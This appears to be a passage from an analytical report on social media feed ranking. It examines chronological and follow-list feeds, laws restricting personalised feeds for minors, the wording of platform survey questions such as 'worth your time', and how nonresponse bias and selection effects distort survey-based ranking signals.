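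The fall in time spent, about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, was therefore mainly an effect of order. People also liked and commented less. The content changed in mixed ways:

- Political content increased on both platforms.
- So did content from sources that Meta had classed as untrustworthy, by more than two-thirds on Facebook, though from a low level.
- Uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half.
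- Facebook users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

The increase in untrustworthy content shows that follow lists don't reliably screen out low-quality content. Much of the untrustworthy content came from the users' own network, and Facebook's ranking had been limiting how much of it they saw. Someone who follows a page full of false health claims may sincerely want to see its posts, and a feed built from her follow list would then misinform her by showing her what she wants.

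Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political polarisation, knowledge or other key attitudes. One explanation, suggested by the experiment on X, is that their participants had built their lists of followed accounts under the algorithm and kept those lists when they left it.

Instagram's figure for 2020 is much smaller than the fall of up to half that Mosseri warned of in September 2026. The two are not directly comparable, since the first is average time spent and the second is the upper end of a range for engagement. But a larger effect today would make sense. In 2020, sorting by time changed little about an Instagram user's feed except the order. Users now watch so many recommended videos that limiting the feed to followed accounts also removes most of what they watch.

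Chronological order also explains Mosseri's complaint about brands and publishers, because it gives each account space in proportion to how often it posts. Suppose a user follows 40 friends who each post once a week and 10 publishers who each post ten times a day. Friends make up 80% of the accounts she follows but write only about 5% of the posts she receives, fewer than 6 of roughly 106 a day.

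A platform can correct this without predicting anything about her, for example by showing no more than one post per account per day. Her friends would then supply about 36% of the feed. Sorting by time is only one way to use a follow list, and it may be a poor one for someone who follows publishers that post often. Critics and companies that point to the weak performance of chronological feeds are often describing a problem with the order of posts rather than the list.

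A chronological feed does not always reduce engagement. In the 2026 simulation that treated users as following only the accounts they had recently retweeted, it increased engagement in about a third of the months. Because such a list leaves out accounts the user has not recently shared, the result may apply more to freshly pruned lists than to the lists people really have.

Users may not notice much difference between the two feeds. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) had people use X's algorithmic and chronological timelines for a week each. The news in their feeds changed quickly and substantially, but their opinions of the platform and of the news they saw stayed largely the same. A week is short, but the finding suggests that a quick satisfaction survey may not be a good way to judge either kind of feed.

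### Follow lists in law

Lawmakers have found the follow list useful because it lets them restrict predictions about a user without leaving her with an empty or random feed. The clearest example is New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, which bars platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. A feed counts as addictive if the platform selects or prioritises posts using information associated with the user or her device.

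One of the Act's exceptions covers posts by an author, page or group that the user has subscribed to. The law treats a subscription as an express request. But the platform must not use other information about the user to decide which of those posts come first. It could sort them by time or by their total number of likes, but not by how likely she is to click on them. The Act thus controls the source of posts fairly tightly but leaves some freedom over their order.

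This approach treats every follow as a sign that the user wants to follow the account, even if she followed it out of courtesy, has forgotten it or followed it at the platform's suggestion. That may be reasonable for a legal rule, because a regulator can check whether a user follows an account but would struggle to check whether she still wants to.

California's SB 976 restricts personalised feeds for minors in a similar way. Meta (2025) challenged the law in court that November on First Amendment free speech grounds, arguing that its services let billions of people share ideas and discuss politics. The dispute is partly about whether Meta is itself speaking when it chooses posts for a user. If Meta loses, the easiest way for it to comply is to offer a feed of followed accounts.

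Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act also covers adults, but it only requires very large platforms to give users the option of a version of each recommender system that is "not based on profiling". EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests. Article 38 does not mention followed accounts, but a feed that shows posts from those accounts, newest first, seems to qualify because it predicts nothing. A system that used the list of followed accounts to guess that a user likes cycling would not qualify, because it would be predicting the user's interests.

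An option of this kind is of little use if the app keeps turning it off. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop Facebook and Instagram from returning Dutch users who had chosen a feed without profiling to the recommended feed when they reopened the apps. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought the case.

The consent judgment that settled the states' case against Meta in August 2026 gave American teenagers the lasting option of a feed without an algorithm that targets them with content meant to keep them scrolling. The office of the California Attorney General calls this a "non-personalized feed". The name is slightly misleading, since two teenagers who follow different people will see different posts, though the feed does not rely on inferences from their behaviour. EPIC notes that the settlement provides for five years of independent audits, and that most of its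 requirements resemble duties that a growing number of states already impose by law.

Instagram began introducing the feed in December 2026 for users aged 13 to 17 with Teen Accounts in most US states. According to Ubergizmo's *Instagram’s New Feed Gives US Teens An Algorithm-Free Option Adults Still Want* (2026), Instagram has had a chronological view since 2022, but people had to select it again every time they opened the app. Teenagers can now make it the default.

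According to Hutchinson, teenagers who choose the Following feed can still open the recommendations in the "For You" feed, and Ubergizmo confirms that they can do so even when a parent has set the default. This suits a teenager who wants to see her friends first and strangers' videos occasionally, but it gives less help to one who hoped the setting would protect her from her own impulses, because the "For You" feed is still one tap away at the top of the screen.

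The option also changes the effect of following an account. Under the ranked feed, following one more account made little difference to what a teenager saw. The Following feed shows all the posts from every account a teenager follows, so those who use it have a reason to keep their lists in order. Their lists may become better evidence of what they want than other Instagram users' lists. Meta could test this by comparing how often teenagers unfollow accounts before and after they switch to the Following feed.

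American adults do not have the same choice (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*), although Ubergizmo calls a chronological default one of the features adult users request most. Adults also cannot use the "Your Algorithm" panel to ask for more from the accounts they follow. They can still open the chronological view by hand on each visit, and those who do so every day give Instagram unusually strong evidence that they would choose it as their default.

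## Survey questions about single items

A user may keep following an account long after she has lost interest in it, and the simplest way to find out whether she still wants it is to ask her. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) describes two such surveys on Facebook. One asked people how interested they were in a particular Page they followed, and the other asked how important a particular group was to them.

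Facebook also asked people which posts were worth their time. It began using the answers to rank links in May 2019 and extended this to photos and videos in August. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop on ranking signals told Cunningham and colleagues that they used surveys about single items.

### What a question can reveal

Someone who likes a photo of a singer at the Grammys may be interested in the awards ceremony, the singer or her dress. The platform can't tell which from the like alone, but it can ask. In 2021 YouTube said that it asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and asks for the reason when a rating is very low or very high.

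A platform can also survey people who give no other feedback on an item, such as someone who scrolls past a video without pressing a button or writing a comment.

Survey questions can reveal engagement that people would rather have avoided. Participants in the Mozilla Foundation's research said they had watched "guilty pleasures", fallen for clickbait or clicked on popular videos by accident, and did not want such videos recommended again. In an interview that PPC Land reported in September 2026, Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. Judged by viewing time alone, that video would look successful.

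Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to check engagement data rather than replace it. A company could see whether past feed changes that raised engagement also improved survey answers. If the answers improved, its content is more like the salad in the paper's party example, and the company can keep learning from clicks. If the answers got worse, the content is more like the chips.

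How much a survey adds depends on the question. In Cunningham's experience, answers to most questions about single items correlate highly with engagement.

### Five questions about one video

Suppose that Nadia, an invented user, watches a news video about a flood that has killed several people in the next town. The footage upsets her, but she learns from it that the road to her mother's house is closed. She might honestly answer five common questions like this:

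| Question | What it is about | Nadia's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating ("What did you think of this video?") | Mostly enjoyment or satisfaction now | Two stars, because it was horrible to watch |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | Reflection afterwards | "Completely", because she learned about the road |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Her existing tastes | "A little", because she seldom follows the news |
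| Do you want to see more or less like this? | Wishes for the future | Less, because she can't face more such footage |
| Is this good for the world? | Effects on other people | Good, because others need the warning |

Ranking by her star ratings would show her less emergency news, while ranking by "worth your time" would show her more. A question about interest match would also count against the video, although she was glad to have seen it. That question is more useful for finding more of what people already like than for finding things they would value but have never looked for.

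Nadia's star rating depends on how she reads the question. If she took it to be about the quality of the reporting, she might give five stars rather than two. YouTube's follow-up question would help, because she could explain what she meant by two stars.

"More or less like this" comes closest to KGI's idea of a forward-looking preference, but "like this" is vague. Nadia wants less disaster footage, not less from the broadcaster. Meta says Facebook predicts whether a user will want to see more or less from the person or Page that shared a post. If Facebook counted her answer against the broadcaster, she could miss its next report of a road closure.

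Some evidence supports this question. Cunningham wrote in 2023 that a recent Facebook prompt asking people whether they wanted to see more posts like the one shown had apparently increased retention and many measures of quality. Meta also places its prediction of whether people want to see more or less from an author in its top group for identifying valuable posts, one group above "worth your time".

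### How wording and scales change the answers

Several people at the 2024 workshop said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so the answers did little to distinguish posts that were somewhat worth people's time from those that were very much worth it.

Survey answers have little influence on ranking when they are similar across posts. Suppose nearly everyone says that both the celebrity quarrel post and the leaking-tap post were worth their time, so the predicted chance of a positive answer is 0.90 for the quarrel post and 0.95 for the tap post. The survey term would need a weight above 9 to put the tap post first. If the platform counted only the most favourable answer as positive, the predictions might spread out to 0.20 and 0.60, as in the original example, where a weight above 1.125 was enough.

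YouTube tried to spread out the answers by changing the options. A 2018 survey offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five are favourable, so people who would all have chosen 4 or 5 can give more varied answers.

This scale loses detail at the bottom, where a dull video and a revolting one both get "not good". It may also favour spectacle over usefulness, since few people would call a clear video about tap washers "absolutely outstanding", even if it saved them the cost of a plumber.

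YouTube counts viewing as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. If most ratings are that high, the rule excludes very little.

Answers also change when the question is about people in general rather than the user. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking users whether a post made them angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Researchers use indirect questions like the second partly because people may not admit to reactions that make them look bad.

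The drawback is that the answers also depend on what users believe about others. A football fan may laugh at a joke about her own club but expect it to anger other supporters. If the platform ranked her feed by that expectation, she would see fewer of the jokes she enjoys.

### Choosing a question for its answers

In 2020, Facebook surveyed users about whether posts were good or bad for the world, which is an especially indirect question. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people.

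Facebook's engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then ranked those posts lower. In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often. A second version demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in the feed than the first version did, but it didn't reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it. A company spokesman told Roose and colleagues that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. But according to an internal summary, the fall in visits led the team to try a different approach.

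Cunningham alleges that platforms test several wordings of a survey question and choose one by comparing the answers with their own measures of quality and sensitive content. He says this produces awkward questions, such as "is this good for the world?" The workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues reports that, according to former Facebook employees, the company chose this question because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation.

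The two accounts are not independent, since the workshop paper cites Cunningham's earlier essay for the claim. But an internal document from 2020 fits the allegation. According to the document, the question was meant to support models that reduce unwanted experiences by demoting posts.

Cunningham argues that platforms want to limit sensitive content without appearing to judge it, so they prefer to justify their decisions by citing what users want. He says that in 2020, engineers on Facebook's News Feed were told to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to refer only to user preferences.

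If the allegation is true, the answers were still the users' own, but Facebook decided which of their opinions to act on. A company might test ten questions about false news stories, find that users rate the stories highly on nine and poorly on one, and keep only that one. Ranking by the answers may benefit the public, but the company can't fairly say that its users asked for it.

"Good for the world" would be a poor measure of a user's own long-term preference even if Facebook had chosen it at random, because the user's answer is more like a vote on what everyone should see. Someone may think celebrity gossip does the world no good and still want some in her feed after thinking it over.

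YouTube has been more open about overruling its users. It acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but says it still does not want to recommend them. This keeps the viewer's opinion separate from the company's judgement, so outsiders can see when the two conflict.

### "Worth your time" and misinformation

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted answers to the "worth your time" question in its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal announcement titled "Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time", which appears to be about the same change.

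Facebook later applied the idea more widely. According to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted by Election Law Blog, surveys had shown that users were tired of strife, and the company began to favour political and health posts that people considered worth their time over posts that merely riled them up.

Cunningham reports that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". This is compatible with the 12% fall, which could happen without users recognising misinformation and rejecting it. Suppose users are equally likely to call a false story and an accurate one worth their time, but the false one gets three times as many comments. If the platform moves weight from predicted comments to predicted survey answers, the false story loses some of its advantage without anyone rating it badly.

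The test is therefore good evidence that adding a survey can change what people see, but weaker evidence about what they think of misinformation. It was also short, and a fall in misinformation does not by itself show that users preferred the new feed.

### A question about coming back

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta propose a survey question about future use. They ask people who have just been shown a video how likely they are to "return to [Platform] to view more posts like this", with five options from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The paper does not name the platform.

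The researchers first tested the wording on eight Americans, who each talked through their reasoning for about half an hour. Seven consistently distinguished the question from asking whether an item was "worth your time" or matched their interests. Eight people can be enough to find confusing wording, but the main survey covered 18 countries, and translations may introduce problems that American volunteers would not notice.

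The survey ran in December 2024 and January 2025. It collected 63,708 answers to the new question, 76,263 to "worth your time" and 58,872 to interest match. The questions appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences between people who responded and those who did not.

Bakhshi and colleagues then checked whether the new question measured something related to the older ones but distinct. They averaged each user's answers within each type of content and compared the averages. The new question correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with interest match, below the 0.85 that would suggest redundancy. Averages are less noisy than single answers, so two answers about a single video would probably correlate less.

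The pattern varied with the topic of the video. For videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself, the new question was closer to "worth your time" (0.69) than to interest match (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, it was closer to interest match (0.65) than to "worth your time" (0.51). People seem to want to return to different kinds of video for different reasons.

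The answers also had little in common with likes, comments and other engagement. They might therefore contain new information, but random answers would produce the same result. To find out which was the case, the researchers tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day.

They counted someone as returning if she watched more than a minimal number of recommended videos. Their basic model used 28 days of past activity, same-day activity, reactions to the video, and facts about the video and the user. They then added the answer to one survey question at a time.

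| Information in the model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Interest match | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who returned than to one who did not, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Only the new question made a significant difference. Among people with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

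These results show that the answers contained some information, but they may partly reflect habit. Someone who opens the app every morning knows that she will be back tomorrow, whatever she thinks of the video. For regular users, past activity already gives the model this information. For people with little history, the answer may supply it, which would explain why the answers helped most for them. Comparing one person's answers about several videos would show how much the answers depend on the videos.

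### The production test

Meta trained a model to predict the answers, then adjusted each video's ranking score according to p, the predicted chance that the user would say she was likely to return:

- If p was above 0.76, the video received a fixed bonus.
- If p was between 0.38 and 0.76, its score did not change.
- If p was below 0.38, it lost β × (0.38 − p), where β sets the size of the penalty.

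A video with p at 0.18 therefore lost twice as much as one at 0.28. Meta chose the lower threshold so that about 60% of the videos below it would get an unfavourable answer. About 40% of the demoted videos would have got a favourable answer, leaving aside neutral answers, which the model did not use.

A randomised experiment lasting 14 days found these changes, with 95% margins of error in brackets:

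| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% (±0.026) |
| Like rate | +0.169% (±0.100) |
| Skip rate | −0.188% (±0.085) |
| Reported content | −1.36% (±0.11) |
| Negative feedback | −1.53% (±0.10) |
| "Not interested" presses | −2.6% (±1.3) |

Bakhshi and colleagues also call these figures percentage points, which makes no sense for sessions because they are a count. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, an increase of 0.03% is about one extra visit a year. Across hundreds of millions of users, that is a large number of visits, but it is a very small effect for a question designed to predict whether users will return.

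The fall in complaints was much larger, which suggests that people got fewer videos they disliked. That is better news for users than the extra visits. However, the fall is not fully independent confirmation, because the prediction model used signs of negative feedback as one of its inputs. Part of the improvement may have come from demoting videos that Meta could already expect people to reject.

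### Expecting to return and wanting to return

Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that predicting next-day return and running a 14-day experiment cannot establish longer-term effects on users, although the paper's subtitle refers to "long-term user value". A longer experiment would still not show whether returning is what the user wants.

An answer to this question is a forecast, which can differ from what the user wants. Someone who stays up too late watching videos of street fights may honestly answer "very likely" because she knows she will do it again, even if she wishes she could stop. Meta would count her answer in favour of the videos, although her long-term preference is to see fewer of them.

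The question can also lead to the opposite mistake, ranking a useful video too low. A man who has fixed his tap with the help of a video may have no reason to come back for more like it, and if he answers "unlikely", the ranking penalises a video that helped him. People may not usually take the question so literally, since their answers for learning and do-it-yourself videos matched their "worth your time" answers fairly closely.

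The prediction test has a similar bias towards the company's interest. "Worth your time" didn't improve predictions of next-day return, but it could still be just as good a measure of what users want. If many people wanted to spend less time on the app, a question that measured this wish perfectly might not help predict visits, or might predict fewer of them.

Beaupré said that YouTube judges long-term value by whether people return and whether they feel the platform delivered. Meta's question covers only whether they return. Moehring and colleagues count survey answers as clear signals, but a user can say clearly what she expects to do without saying what she wants.

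A small change in wording would help to separate whether people expect to return from whether they want to. A platform could ask half of a random sample how likely they are to return for more videos like this, and the other half how much they want to. The answers would probably be similar for most videos. Where people expected to return much more often than they wanted to, the platform would have found content that keeps bringing them back against their own wishes.

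## Who answers, and how far they represent all users

Even a well-worded question can mislead a platform if the people who answer it differ from those who don't. Having few answers is a smaller problem, because a thousand can describe a whole country well if the people who give them are representative of it. Getting a representative group to answer is much harder than getting a thousand answers.

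### What representative means

A set of answers is representative for a given question if its average equals the average the platform would get if everyone in the population answered. Matching the population's mix of ages or countries is neither necessary nor enough. A sample of mostly men can be representative on a question where men and women agree and unrepresentative on one where they differ. Even with the right mix of men and women, a sample can be unrepresentative if happier men and happier women are more likely to answer.

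Four different gaps can make survey answers unrepresentative:

| Gap | Who or what is missing | Can weighting the answers close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the platform | People who never joined or have left | No, because the survey contains none of them |
| Not asked | Users whom the survey misses or seldom reaches | Yes, if every user had a known chance of getting the question |
| Not answering | Users who see the question and ignore it | Partly, if the platform can predict who answers |
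| Not shown | Items that the ranking never put in front of anyone | Only for items that had some chance of appearing |

A platform's satisfaction rate can rise because dissatisfied users leave. If 56 of 100 users are satisfied and ten of the dissatisfied ones delete the app, the satisfied share rises to 56 of 90, or 62%, although nobody's experience has improved. This matters little to a company that only wants to rank posts for its remaining users, but a great deal to anyone judging whether the platform has served people well, since those it served worst may be the first to leave.

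A platform can misjudge its own signals if it only has data on the posts that users saw. Suppose it has 400 posts, of which half would draw many clicks and half would get good survey answers. The two qualities are unrelated, so there are 100 posts of each combination. The feed shows every post except the 100 that would do poorly on both measures. Of the posts shown, half of those with many clicks get good survey answers, but all of those with few clicks do. An analyst would conclude that posts with many clicks tend to get worse survey answers, even though the two are unrelated across all 400 posts. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this problem when companies compare engagement with quality using only the items that users saw.

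Statisticians describe such data as "missing not at random". *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that the preferences a system observes no longer represent all preferences. To measure the difference, Marlin and colleagues asked people to rate randomly chosen items and compared these ratings with those for items people had picked themselves. They found a clear selection bias. A platform could do the same by adding a few random posts to each feed, though users would have to put up with some bad ones.

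### Asking in random sessions

Facebook picks random viewing sessions in which to ask users how well a video matches their interests, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). This gives every session the same chance of a survey, but it doesn't give every user the same chance. Take an invented platform with two kinds of user:

| | Share of users | Sessions a week | Satisfied | Sessions a week per 100 users |
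|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 20% | 20 | 80% | 400 |
| Occasional users | 80% | 2 | 50% | 160 |

Suppose 20% of users are frequent users, of whom 80% are satisfied, and the rest are occasional users, of whom 50% are satisfied. The true share of satisfied users is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%. Suppose also that each frequent user has ten times as many sessions as each occasional user. If the platform asks in random sessions and everyone answers, 400 of every 560 answers come from frequent users, 320 of them satisfied, and 160 come from occasional users, 80 of them satisfied. The survey result is (320 + 80)/560, or about 71%.

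To correct this, the platform can divide each answer by the number of sessions the person has. An answer from a frequent user then counts as 1/20 and one from an occasional user as 1/2:

(320/20 + 80/2) / (400/20 + 160/2) = 56/100 = 56%

The correction works because the platform can tell from its logs how likely each user was to get the question. But it makes the estimate less precise, since each occasional user's answer now counts ten times as much as a frequent user's. By a common approximation, the 560 weighted answers give an estimate about as precise as 244 answers from randomly chosen users would. Sampling users instead of sessions would avoid much of this loss of precision.

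The uncorrected 71% correctly measures the share of sessions that belong to satisfied users. A company selling advertisements might care more about that figure. KGI's standard concerns users, so someone who opens the app twice a week should count as much as someone who opens it twenty times.

Meta weights its survey answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, but does not explain how in its article. It lists reducing bias in survey sampling and delivery as future work.

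### When satisfied users answer more often

Now suppose that the same platform samples users fairly, but satisfied users answer 4% of the time and dissatisfied users only 2%. It asks 10,000 people:

- 5,600 are satisfied, and 224 of them answer.
- 4,400 are dissatisfied, and 88 of them answer.

Of the 312 answers, 72% are positive, although the true figure is still 56%. Weighting by activity lowers the estimate only from 71.8% to 71.1%. It can restore frequent users to 20% of the sample, but satisfied people in both groups are still more likely to have answered. If the platform also sampled by session and corrected for neither problem, it would get 83%.

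Someone who knew the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users could correct the survey by counting each positive answer as 1/0.04 = 25 people and each negative one as 1/0.02 = 50. The platform can't calculate these weights, because only 312 of 10,000 people answered and it doesn't know how many of the other 9,688 were satisfied.

What it can do is work out how much its result depends on the assumption. If 72% of answers are positive, the true figure would be:

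| How often satisfied users answer, relative to dissatisfied ones | True share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 84% |
| Equally often | 72% |
| 1.5 times as often | 63% |
| Twice as often | 56% |
| Three times as often | 46% |

Real response rates are about as low as in this example. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) studied a large commercial recommender system at Google where people answered roughly 2% of surveys. Response rates were higher in the parts of the data with higher satisfaction scores.

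Customer service is one of the few settings where researchers can estimate how people who answer differ from people who don't, because every customer leaves a record of what they said. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods company, only 6% of which ended with a rating. They used a language model to predict each customer's satisfaction from the conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average prediction was 3.62 for customers who gave a rating and 2.91 for those who didn't.

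Both averages are predictions, and nobody could check the second one. Among customers who left a rating in the chat, the model's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.65. Some of its largest errors occurred when a problem stayed unresolved but the customer still gave a high score, perhaps for a polite handover. If people who skipped the rating had more unresolved problems, the model may have underestimated their satisfaction. Hong and Potteiger also work for the company whose software produced the scores. Their result suggests that satisfied customers answer more often in that setting, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

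The direction of the bias depends partly on how a company asks. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) points out that a permanent feedback button attracts people who are pleased or annoyed more than people with neutral opinions. A pop-up question gets answers from some people who would never have pressed the button, but it irritates others. Ratings from a button and ratings from a pop-up can therefore differ even when users' opinions haven't changed. The few percent of users who adjust feed controls are also a self-selected sample.

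Paying people to answer surveys might raise response rates. POPROX, a news service that researchers use to test recommender systems on volunteers, found that very few of its readers completed its weekly surveys, even though the team tried to keep them short. According to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025), the team is investigating whether it needs to offer incentives. But if payment appeals mostly to people who need the money or have time to spare, the responses could be biased toward those people instead.

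### Why a randomised test does not remove the problem

*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that even a randomised test of two versions of a feed can give the wrong result when people are free to ignore the survey, because the change being tested may also affect who answers. If the bias is the same in both groups, such as when satisfied users answer twice as often in each, both results will be too high, but the better feed should still come out ahead.

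Suppose the old and new feeds both satisfy 56% of users, and satisfied users answer surveys 4% of the time with either feed. Dissatisfied users answer 2% of the time with the old feed but only 1.5% with the new one, because it makes them less patient with surveys. The positive share of answers then rises from 72% to 77%, even though the new feed satisfies no more users than the old one.

Random assignment ensures that the two groups of users are alike at the start, but the people who answer in one group may still differ from those who answer in the other. A simple warning sign is a difference in response rates between the groups. In this example the rate falls from 3.1% to 2.9%, which would be easy to overlook.

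### How much a large sample is worth

Large platforms can collect millions of answers, and it is tempting to assume that with so many, the errors average out. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed how wrong this can be. He proved that the error of any sample average is exactly:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

- ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether people answer and what their answer would be.
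- f is the share of the population that answers.
- σ is the standard deviation of the answers, meaning how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, it is 0.5.

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every dataset, as long as the recorded answers are true. If whether users respond is unrelated to what they would say, ρ is close to zero and so is the error.

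Suppose a platform has 2 billion users, half of them satisfied, and collects 20 million answers, so f is 0.01. If the correlation is only 0.005, the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 0.025. The survey result would be about 52.5% satisfied instead of 50%.

A truly random sample of 400 people would typically miss by the same 2.5 percentage points. More precisely, the number of random answers that would do as well is:

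f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 404

A correlation of 0.005 is negligible in everyday terms. It arises if satisfied users answer 1.05% of the time and dissatisfied users 0.95% of the time, a difference few companies would notice. In the earlier example, with rates of 4% and 2%, the correlation is about 0.06. At that level, the survey is no more accurate than one of about ten randomly chosen users, however many users the platform has.

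The usual margin of error does not reveal this bias. With 20 million answers, the margin is about 0.02 percentage points, but the actual error is 2.5 points, over a hundred times larger. Meng calls this the "Big Data Paradox", because more data makes people surer of a wrong result. In a town of 10,000 people with the same correlation and the same 1% response, the bias would also be 2.5 points. But the margin of error for those 100 answers would be about 10 points, so nobody would think the result was exact.

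Meng took the figure of 0.005 from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, in which the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as answers from 400 voters chosen at random.

Calculating ρ requires the true average from an outside source, because the survey data include only people who answered. A platform has no official count of its satisfied users, so the best evidence on what large online surveys get wrong comes from topics where official counts exist.

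### The vaccine surveys

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with official counts of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of answers | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
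| Whom it could reach | Active Facebook users | Households with a known email address or mobile number | A panel recruited by post, with tablets for people without internet access |
| Weighted by education and race | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overestimate by mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4 points |

The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its margins of error included the official figure in ten of eleven waves. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly answers gave a less accurate estimate than ten randomly sampled answers would have. The official counts also had errors, but Bradley and colleagues found that errors of 5% or 10% would not explain the gap.

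The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination partly because it had too few people with no more than a high-school education. They made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of American adults, and they were less likely to have had a vaccine. Weighting by education would have reduced the error, but the Census survey did that and still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points, so the people who answered must have differed from those who didn't within each education group.

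Facebook could only invite people who were using Facebook, so the survey also missed people outside the platform, the first gap in the table. It isn't clear how much of the 17 points this accounts for. In a survey about the feed itself, the missing opinions would be those of people who gave up on Facebook, since people who have never used it have no opinion of its ranking.

The errors also grew, from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points by May, so the surveys got the trend wrong as well as the level. This is a problem for companies that distrust the exact figure in a satisfaction survey but rely on its changes over time. The Facebook survey's ranking of the states by vaccination rate also barely agreed with the official ranking in March, though it agreed much more closely by May.

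*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) describes a similar case in India. A survey of Facebook users there, which typically had 25,000 responses, was less accurate about vaccination in 2021 than a survey with 2,700.

### Weighting by the chance of an answer

The usual remedy for nonresponse extends the correction for sessions. If a person had a 1% chance of answering, her answer stands for 100 people like her. If another person had a 4% chance, his stands for 25. This is inverse-probability weighting, and it depends on three assumptions:

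- Everyone has some chance of answering. No weight can make up for people who never do.
- The estimated chances are accurate.
- Among people who look alike in the platform's data, those who answer feel the same on average as those who don't.

The platform knows the chance that it will sample a given session, but it has to predict the chance that a user will respond. Christakopoulou and colleagues built a neural network with two outputs. One predicts whether a user will answer a survey about a given item, and it learns from every survey the system has shown. The other predicts how satisfied the user would say they were, and it can learn only from answered surveys. During training, each answer is weighted in inverse proportion to the predicted chance of getting it, so answers from people who seldom respond count more.

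If someone's predicted chance of answering is very low, such as 0.1%, their answer would count as 1,000 people, so one careless tap could distort the model. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore cap the weights, using the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rates as limits. If those were 1% and 3%, every weight would lie between 33 and 100. This makes the results steadier but leaves some of the bias, especially for the people least likely to answer.

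The correction reduced prediction errors for surveys that were unlikely to be answered, without making the others worse. In a live test, unsatisfying experiences fell overall. They fell most in the groups of users with the lowest response rates, while the group with the highest rate did slightly worse. Christakopoulou and colleagues formed these groups by randomly assigning users to buckets and then sorting the buckets by response rate. Each group could therefore include both people who answer and people who don't, so the test doesn't directly show how people who never answer fared.

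TikTok engineers used the same idea for survey questions that appear between videos, such as whether the user liked a video or whether it was suitable for TikTok. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes the model they trained to predict who would submit an answer. One of its most useful inputs was how many surveys the person had submitted before.

The correction made the most difference for reluctant users. In the quarter of cases with the lowest predicted chance of an answer, the AUC for predicting dislikes rose from 0.71 to 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the same quarter, people reported sexual content almost four times as often as the uncorrected model predicted, and still nearly twice as often as the corrected model predicted.

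Yu and colleagues also applied the weights when they evaluated the change. In the raw survey answers, the rate at which users reported sexual content fell by 1.4%. With the weights, which made reluctant users' answers count for more, it fell by 3.9%. The larger figure may be closer to the truth, but it relies on the same predictions of who answers that the engineers had used in training, so any error in those predictions would affect the evaluation too.

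Both teams could check their models only against users who answered surveys. Users who answer one survey in a hundred may resemble those who answer none, but nobody has shown this.

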